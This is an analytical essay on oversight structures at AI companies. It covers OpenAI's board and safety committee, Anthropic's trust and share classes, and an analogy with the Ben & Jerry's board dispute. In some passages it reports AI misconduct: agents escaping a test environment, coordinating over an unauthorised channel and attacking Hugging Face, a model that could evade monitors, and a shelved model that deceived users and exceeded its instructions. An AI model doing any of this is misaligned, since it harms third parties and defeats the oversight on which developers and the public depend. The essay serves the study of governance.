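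Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. The company said it was following the merger agreement, but co-founder Ben Cohen argued that it had added them improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of choosing friends over independent candidates for the board and channelling about $350,000 from the company's charitable foundation to a nonprofit Mittal had founded (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Mittal's lawyer called the accusations part of a campaign of intimidation.

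Ben & Jerry's independent board and foundation were still suing Magnum on December 1, 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026). The foundation says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, but Magnum disputes this account.

If Magnum's accusations are true, the case involves two kinds of capture. The board chose its own members and gradually came to favour its chair's friends and causes. The owner it was meant to check then rewrote the rules to replace the board.

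### Whether investors should be able to dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter see the case as a warning to AI companies. They call people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission "guardians". They find only three companies that combined guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that guardians can do too much, hurting investors and defeating their own purpose. Guardians can also do too little by giving in to commercial pressure, which is the usual criticism.

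The second example is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, when about 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. All but one of the original directors then left. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with it.

Fried and Reiter therefore favour a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's shareholders can. They argue that guardians who fear dismissal will avoid unreasonable decisions, and that investors are unlikely to dismiss them when humanity is really at risk. If investors did try, public criticism or the threat of government action might stop them.

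The evidence for this is thin. Two failures are a small sample, and Unilever's shares fell in 2021 around the time it also published disappointing results. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Neither of Ben & Jerry's owners had a kill switch, yet Unilever prevailed through its control of the money and the staff, and Magnum later replaced the directors by changing the eligibility rules. The case is at least as good an argument for giving guardians more means to enforce their decisions. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Either way, an AI board should know how the company could get round a stop order before issuing one.

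The opposite worry is that an override defeats the purpose of having guardians. Gioino (2026) raises it in the title of *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, and Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch would substantially weaken guardians' ability to protect society.

Suppose releasing a model now carries a 5% chance of an accident costing $200 billion, and a delay that would prevent the accident costs the company $3 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. But if investors would bear only a tenth of the accident's cost, the delay saves them an expected $1 billion, and they do better by dismissing the guardians. Public opinion might restrain them, but only if the public knows about the danger and believes in it. Even without a vote to dismiss them, guardians who expect one may never order the delay.

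If investors insist on an override, the rules can limit it to removing reckless guardians. The override could require published reasons, take effect only after several months, and leave any safety stop in force. The usual appointers, not the investors, would choose the replacements. Investors could still remove a board that blocked everything, but could not use the override to push through a particular release.

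### Testing the safeguards

Staggered terms are the standard protection against a sudden takeover. If members serve seven-year terms that end one a year, a new appointer needs four years to choose a majority, or less if members leave early. If each member has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the appointer has about a 72% chance of gaining a majority within three years and about a 24% chance within two. The rules could limit an appointer to two new members in any two years and let the fallback appointer fill any further vacancies.

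In Delaware, staggered terms also make directors harder to remove. Holders of a majority of shares can normally remove directors without cause, but if the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise.

A nine-year term limit disqualified three Ben & Jerry's directors at once, so staggered terms would not have protected them. Any new term limit, code of conduct or eligibility rule should apply only to members appointed after its adoption, unless the members approve it by the supermajority required for other amendments.

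A rule that members can be removed only for cause protects members little if the appointer decides what counts as cause. An outside arbitrator could decide instead, after five of the other six members have voted for removal. This keeps a bad member in place for longer, which is a serious drawback if an accusation like Magnum's is true, so the arbitrator should be able to suspend the member during the case and let an alternate serve. Protection written into US law has also been insecure since *Trump v. Slaughter*, and even the exception for the Federal Reserve's governors had only a five-to-four majority, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026).

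Party balance failed at the Federal Trade Commission. The commission typically has three members from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, and President Trump dismissed both Democrats. The law caps one party's seats at three but does not require the other party to have any. Splitting the power to appoint members works better, because no appointer can remove another's members. Reserving seats for different interests can also fail, because a seat meant for an independent scientist may go to one whose laboratory depends on the company's grants. The rules should therefore cover members' income as well as their job titles.

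On an oversight body of seven, no more than one member should also serve on the company's board, and none should hold company shares. The company will object that the oversight body loses expertise, but it can still send people to present evidence and answer questions, as long as they leave before the members debate and vote.

The board also needs its own money. The company could pay several years of salaries, testing costs and legal fees into a separate account in advance, so that it cannot stop the payments during a dispute. Given the Ben & Jerry's ruling, the founding documents should state that members can go to court to enforce the board's rules, including those on appointment and removal, and that the account will cover the cost of doing so.

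Poorly drafted conflict-of-interest rules can leave a board unable to act. If four of seven members hold shares in a rival AI company and all must leave the room, the three who remain cannot meet a quorum of four. A company could cause the same problem by suing members personally and then arguing that the lawsuit makes them biased. Delaware law has long let directors with a conflict count towards the quorum, and an AI board can do the same. An alternate chosen by the same appointer would vote in the conflicted member's place, so the number of votes needed would stay the same. The members without a conflict should decide who has one, and nothing the company does to a member should count as a conflict unless the member gains from it.

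## OpenAI's boards and safety committee

Unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had authority over only part of their company's affairs, OpenAI's directors had authority over the whole company in November 2023, because the nonprofit they governed controlled the business behind ChatGPT. They still lost a dispute with their chief executive within five days. OpenAI's current rules date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure under certain conditions.

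### The vote to dismiss Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board began 2023 with nine directors. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left by the summer, and The New York Times reported that the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

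On November 17 the three outsiders and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board, the narrowest possible majority of six directors. If Sutskever had sided with the other two employees, the vote would have tied and Altman would have kept his job. A board that still had nine directors would have needed five votes. The stalemate over appointments therefore made it easier to dismiss the chief executive by leaving the board smaller.

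The staff's threat, in their letter to the board, to leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. On November 20 Sutskever expressed regret and signed the letter. But the board had only four members after Altman and Brockman lost their seats, so the three outsiders could still outvote Sutskever. No rule obliged them to take Altman back, but they agreed to late on November 21. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

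The voting rules allowed four board members to dismiss Altman, but did not force them to reverse the decision. They had a majority for the dismissal throughout, and gave way because the company would otherwise have had hardly any staff.

The directors could have prepared better. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, Sutskever testified that he had considered concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Yet the directors, who had made her interim chief executive, had not secured her support, and she also signed the staff's letter.

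The board's rules are partly to blame for how it reached its decision. According to Brockman, the other directors met Altman without their chair. Toner has said they kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything possible to stop it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the vote to a loss of trust rather than worries about safety. A director who voted for the dismissal gave a somewhat different impression at the trial. Piedmont Exedra reported that the director's testimony suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

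Requiring notice to every director, or a fifth vote, might have prevented the dismissal. Neither would have helped a board determined to go through with it, because the staff could still leave.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a *public benefit corporation*, OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company legally bound to balance profit with a stated public purpose. OpenAI Group's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The conditions in the California Attorney General's memorandum closely match those in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

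| Decision | Who makes it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | Only the Foundation's board | Neither state's conditions give a number |
| Remove a company director | The Foundation's board | Neither state's conditions give a number |
| Remove a company director | The company's shareholders | Two thirds, for no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months |
| Halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee | Neither state's conditions give a number |

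The company's certificate of incorporation gives shareholders the power to remove directors, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at the time. If it opposed a removal, and every share carried one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach the required two thirds. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need 78%. The Foundation also chooses the replacement for any director the shareholders remove.

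On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the one directors of a public benefit corporation normally have, but it limits their reasons without dictating their votes. A director who sincerely believes that a quick release serves humanity can vote for one, and if a director's real reason were money, an outsider would find that hard to prove.

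Both states also limited the overlap between the two boards. In October 2025 every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair must stay off the company's board, and within a year at least one more Foundation director had to be off it too.

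Unlike the Ben & Jerry's agreement, these conditions have an outside enforcer. California's attorney general can sue over a broken promise without owning shares or holding a board seat. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

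### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety. According to OpenAI (2024), its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Altman, the chief executive, therefore helped review the safety of his own company's products. In September 2024 the board made the committee an independent oversight body under Kolter, and Altman and Taylor left it. OpenAI said in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

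The memorandum confirms that the committee can halt even a release that passes the company's risk thresholds. This matters because the company's managers write those thresholds and can change them.

In November 2025, the committee had four members, Kolter and three directors who also sat on the company's board (Fortune, 2025). On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The committee now has five members if the other four have stayed.

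Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will step aside from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore loses some of his expertise, but his committee vote is unaffected.

Christiano seems unlikely to approve releases automatically. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also writes that the committee's other members take these issues seriously, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify.

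### Whether OpenAI met the overlap deadline

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Christiano appears to meet that requirement, since he joined the Foundation about seven weeks before the deadline and is a non-voting observer on the company's board, not a director.

The California memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already in office in October 2025. If so, an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. Delaware's condition only requires two directors who do not sit on both boards. Christiano meets that condition, and as an outsider he probably serves its purpose better than a former company director would.

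The Foundation-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, are a minority on the committee even though the requirement is met. The committee has five members and decides by majority, so the three from the company's board win every vote if they agree, as they did when it had four members. Kolter and Christiano can decide a matter only if one of the other three joins them or enough of the others are absent. They are an even smaller minority on the Foundation's full board.

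Christiano's arrival makes the committee more likely to have a quorum. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, a committee's quorum is a majority of its serving members, so a committee of four or five needs three. If each member misses one meeting in five, a committee of five lacks a quorum about a third as often as a committee of four.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

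Neither report mentions the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objects that a private company should not make it. The public evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI's managers shelved the model, but it does not show whether the committee played any part.

The committee may still have played a part privately. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up other releases. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. His testimony is the best available evidence that the committee has real power, although the models involved and the length of the delays are not public.

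The Astra decision is weak evidence about that power, because the managers themselves wanted to wait. A harder test would be a release that managers and investors wanted but the committee opposed. The staff who defended Altman in 2023 might threaten to leave over an indefinite delay, though perhaps not over a two-week one.

OpenAI has also become less open about the committee's role in releases. In 2024 it reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the release without mentioning the committee. It reports that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. If the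 committee approved the release, it would be useful to know why it accepted that risk.

### What critics say, and OpenAI's answers

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had met five, including the one on the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed that OpenAI had met eight more for which there was little public evidence. It rated one commitment partly met, one uncertain and two not yet due. It judged that OpenAI may have broken the other three, which concern the duty to consider only the mission, the resources the company gives the Foundation, and the requirement that most company directors be independent.

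The charge about the mission rests mainly on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". They fixed a server that the agents had crashed on July 4 and resumed the tests three days later. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack.

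This shows poor judgment more clearly than a breach of duty. Staff who thought only about humanity could have made the same mistake, and there is no public evidence that directors put profit first. The complaint about resources is stronger. The committee's members are part-time, and the critics found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The company must supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, so the committee could probably get more help if the board asked for it.

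The complaint about independence concerns directors' outside interests. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are major OpenAI customers. The company's own board decides who counts as independent. In its 2025 statement, the group also pointed to the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed, even though its committee is supposed to ignore money.

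The critics also argue that OpenAI weakened its safety rules in May 2026, when it published a narrower framework for complying with new laws. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But that framework dates from April 2025 and sets no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, so the committee had no published standard for judging GPT-6 Astra. In August, after the Hugging Face attack had exposed the problem, OpenAI said it would update the framework.

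OpenAI also disputes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 it disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. It says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He may only have been describing where the safety researchers work, but "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body whose committee can halt a release.

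### Quorum, ties and vacancies

Neither state's conditions set a quorum or a voting threshold for the committee. These may be set in a board resolution of September 15, 2024, or in the contract that gives the committee its rights over the company, but OpenAI has published neither document. If those documents don't set them either, Delaware's ordinary rules apply, and very few votes can decide a matter.

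| Members serving | Quorum | Fewest votes that can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two people could therefore decide whether OpenAI releases a model, and if enough members left, one person could. The same kind of shrinking quorum kept the Chemical Safety Board operating with a single member. At OpenAI, a board made up mostly of company directors can appoint or replace committee members. The conditions require advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership.

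The effect of a tie is also unclear, because the memorandum describes the committee's power in two ways. One paragraph gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, so a tie would hold a release back. Another gives it the authority to halt a release, so a tie on a motion to halt would allow it. Five members cannot tie if all attend and vote, but if each misses one meeting in five, four will be present at about 43% of the meetings that have a quorum.

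OpenAI's earlier descriptions do not settle which version applies. Under the memorandum, the approval right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring, and in February 2025 OpenAI described that practice as a power to delay. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the committee as having the final decision on new models, which sounds more like approval. Publishing the relevant sentence of the contract would answer the question. Publishing which decisions count as "safety and security" would also help, since a company that can classify a release as something else can avoid the vote.

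The conditions do not cover vacancies either. The chair must be a director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only one. If Kolter had resigned, the Foundation would have needed to find a new director or persuade an existing one to leave the company's board. Christiano could now take over, but the Foundation would again be one director short. Neither state's conditions set a deadline for replacing either director or name anyone to choose a successor if the Foundation's directors disagree, as they did in 2023.

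### Emergency stops

The committee has explicit power to halt a release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the models involved. The committee also oversees development and can require "mitigation measures", which might include stopping a test or a training run. But the memorandum describes halting a release as the furthest these measures go, so the company could argue that the committee has no power to stop a training run. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, but it has not said whether the committee asked for the pause.

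The committee also has to learn of an emergency in time to act. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's board regularly receives and to any other safety information it gets. If managers do not tell that board about a problem, he has no stated right to hear about it. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, which is useful but happens after the damage.

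The safeguards that accompany OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, include a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A committee of part-time directors could not meet that quickly, and probably could not meet within a day. The published conditions do not specify whether Kolter could order such a stop alone, how long it would last, or whether managers could restart the model before the committee met.

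## Anthropic's board and trust

OpenAI gave a committee of directors the power to halt a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on an outside trust that chooses most of its board. The trust does not vote on releases, so its influence depends on keeping the board seats it appoints filled. One of those seats fell vacant in May 2026. Anthropic then rewrote its voting rules for its initial public offering, which began on November 19, 2026.

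### The trust before the offering

Anthropic presented the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a remedy for a gap in company law. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reason to put shareholders first. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but people who might be harmed by an AI accident cannot. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public cannot hold them to account. The trust was meant to provide that accountability. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold special Class T shares that let them elect and remove some of the directors.

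According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design, but promised the trust a majority within four years. The trust got its majority ahead of that deadline. Kingston quotes the company's announcement of April 14, 2026, that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave trust-appointed directors a majority. Less than seven weeks later, Jay Kreps resigned from another of the trust's seats.

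In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) used the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic amended in September to work out who fills each seat. The preferred shares in the last row are the kind that investors in a private company usually hold.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat empty |
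| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

### What changed with the offering

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of shares. Only Class A and Class N carry a right to the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
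| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (The Information) reports that the founders had no extra voting power before this and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. They now keep their 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their own shares. Each founder has pledged to donate 80%. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares,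 and together the founders own about a tenth of the company.

With the new share, the trust still fills four of the board's seven seats, but the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, now choose the other three. Before the offering, investors elected one of those three directors, and that director might have sided with the trust's directors in a dispute over safety. A director chosen by the founders is less likely to do so.

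### One empty seat

When all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. With one trust seat empty, each side has three. According to loops, the September certificate lets the chief executive break ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the three directors outside the trust's seats, so if those three agree, this rule lets them win every vote that all six attend.

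| Situation | Trust's directors present | Other directors present | Who wins if each side votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, everyone attends | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| One trust seat empty, everyone attends | 3 | 3 | The chief executive's side |
| One trust seat empty, one trust director absent | 2 | 3 | The other directors |
| One trust seat empty, one other director absent | 3 | 2 | The trust's directors |

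In the second row, the release goes ahead however the motion is worded. The chief executive votes against a motion to stop it, which fails, or for a motion to approve it, which passes. The tie rule therefore removes the protection that the trust's directors would get from requiring board approval for a release. Without the rule, a tied motion to approve would fail, and they could block the release.

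Amodei could not break a tie on a motion to dismiss him, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest, but a tied motion would fail anyway. Under Delaware's ordinary voting rule, the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote unless Amodei left the meeting, in which case three of the remaining five would be enough.

The three could also stay away from meetings. Delaware's ordinary quorum for seven seats is four, so the other three directors could not meet without them. That would stop the board from acting, but a release might still go ahead if it needs no board vote. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to leave release decisions to the board.

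The trust can also lose its majority to absences when every seat is filled. If each director independently misses one meeting in five, the trust's directors outnumber the others at 63% of the meetings that reach a quorum and equal them at 28%. With one trust seat empty, they outnumber the others at only 27% of such meetings and equal them at 45%. Directors would presumably try to attend a vote on a dangerous model, but illness and conflicts of interest would still keep some away.

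These examples assume that directors vote in blocs, which is the worst case for the trust. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan do not take orders from the trustees, and the other three may disagree among themselves. But even if all six voted independently, the tie rule would give the chief executive a third of the voting power by Banzhaf's measure and each other director 13%.

The vacancy affects committees too. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold trust seats. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree. A third member would let the committee decide when one member is absent or disagrees.

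The trust can solve the problem by appointing one person, and loops urged it to do so. By October 7 the seat had been empty for more than four months. The published rules that loops describes set no deadline for filling it and name nobody else who could.

### Whether the tie rule and the vacancy outlasted the offering

The public record does not establish how Anthropic's board would resolve a tie or handle an empty seat. The prospectus's cover page gives the trust's directors a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. This guarantees them four of the seven seats but not a majority of the members in office, so a vacancy can leave the board evenly split. The cover page does not mention a tie rule or an empty seat.

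loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the offering closed, so the September tie rule may have gone. The final certificate would show whether it has. Delaware supplies copies of certificates on request, which is how the author of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* obtained the earlier versions.

If the rule survived, the offering made it more powerful. In September the Amodeis needed an investor-elected director to reach three votes. Now the founders can choose all three non-trust directors, so one empty trust seat could give them control of the board.

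### How four trustees break a tie

The trust also has a vacancy. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Only Shah remains from the original five. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

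Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, which determines how the trustees vote and what happens if they split two to two. If they decide by a majority of those in office, a decision needs three of the four votes. If each trustee is independently as likely to support a candidate for the board as to oppose one, they tie 37.5% of the time.

A tie among the trustees, who are meant to check the company, also weakens the trust's position on the board and would give the chief executive more power. If the trustees split over whom to appoint, the board seat stays empty, and under the September rule the chief executive then breaks ties among the directors.

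The one-year terms could make a split worse. Suppose the trustees split into two camps of two and tie over re-electing one of them. If that trustee has to leave when the term ends, the other camp has two of the three remaining votes and can fill both empty seats. Control of the trust would depend on whose term ended first. A holdover rule would prevent this, and the trust agreement may contain one.

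Short terms also make it easy for trustees to lose their seats over a disagreement, since each needs the others' votes to be re-elected every year. But they let the trust replace a member who is not doing the job.

### When the founders disagree

The founders' share has a published tie rule. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the founders' 50.1% also counts in favour, so the proposal gets 60% overall. The Class A shareholders then decide the result, including the founders, who still vote their own Class A shares.

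Letting a shareholder vote settle a deadlock among the founders always produces a decision, but it favors founders who agree with most shareholders. Those founders have little reason to compromise with the others, because a deadlock hands the decision to voters who share their view. The rule would matter most if someone offered a very high price for the company. Investors would probably want to accept, and if the founders split, investors could outvote the founders who wanted to refuse. The board would still have to approve the sale first.

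The rule also lets fewer people control the 50.1% share of general votes as founders leave. With seven founders, four must agree, but if only three remain, two are enough. The share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

### The employee vote

The Class E shares let employees other than the co-founders vote on a few matters. These appear to include disputes over a "designated" director, which pass from the board's nominating committee to an employee vote.

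An employee vote has clear advantages for ending deadlock, because thousands of voters almost never tie and no small group can stop the vote by staying away. It is less convincing as a protection against capture, because the company hires, promotes and dismisses the voters. At OpenAI in 2023, staff overwhelmingly sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees may be more cautious about safety than its investors, but many also own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. A secret ballot would at least keep managers from seeing how individuals voted.

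The first stage is not independent of the founders either. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power to elect most of the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to KSL.

### After the founders

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size. Members will serve three-year terms, and only one group will face election each year. With seven seats, the groups would presumably have three, two and two members.

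The trust would still elect a majority of the board, so staggered terms would mainly slow a change in the other three seats. They would matter more if the Class T share also disappeared and ordinary shareholders elected all seven directors. A hostile investor would then need two annual elections instead of one to replace a majority. KSL reports that even if Class T passed to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

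These provisions would formally bind a hostile owner's directors, but a court would have to decide whether a particular release broke them. The power to choose directors is more immediate. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. If the trust still had four trustees and decided by majority, three people could then choose most of the board, and the trustees would keep choosing each other.

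### The shareholder override

In 2023 Anthropic wanted a trust that nobody could easily undo when the stakes were high, but it doubted that it had designed the trust correctly at the first attempt. It expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. As a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to have more experience by then and less need to experiment.

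Anthropic did not publish the voting thresholds for its failsafe. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found a threshold in an earlier version of the certificate that shareholders could meet in two ways. One required several groups of shareholders to approve separately, including holders of at least 75% of the votes of most preferred shares. The other required 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's shares. The paper left open whether this was the failsafe Anthropic had described or whether that failsafe was in the trust agreement.

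The September 2026 certificate contains no such override, according to loops. It allows the trust's shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agree. loops therefore assumes that any way for shareholders to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

If an 85% rule survived there and counted the founders' share, the offering would have changed who can use it. Ordinary shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they could not reach 85% without the founders. The founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes on top of their own 50.1%.

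Another override seems to have replaced it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders probably could not do this quickly.

The argument for an override depends partly on who holds it. Fried and Reiter meant their "kill switch" for investors, and judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", and the founders and employees do that work. If they hold the override, the trust is a weaker check on management, and investors would need the founders' cooperation to use the override.

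### Too weak or too strong

The older complaint is that the trust is weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might be able to overrule the trust and objected to the secrecy of its agreement. In the discussion that followed, a commenter summed up the worry as governance that might be "ineffective by design". *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reviewed the certificates and concluded that these concerns still stood in some form, but counted it as a small point in Anthropic's favour that the certificates contained nothing worse.

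The prospectus supports part of this criticism. According to Popular AI, it gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, so the trustees act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This gives them time to object through their directors, though three directors without the tie-breaking vote could do little to act on the objection.

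Another concern is that none of the current four trustees has made a career in AI safety, though the original trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds matter less if they choose directors who understand the risks, but the two directors on Anthropic's safety committee come from a drug company and the White House.

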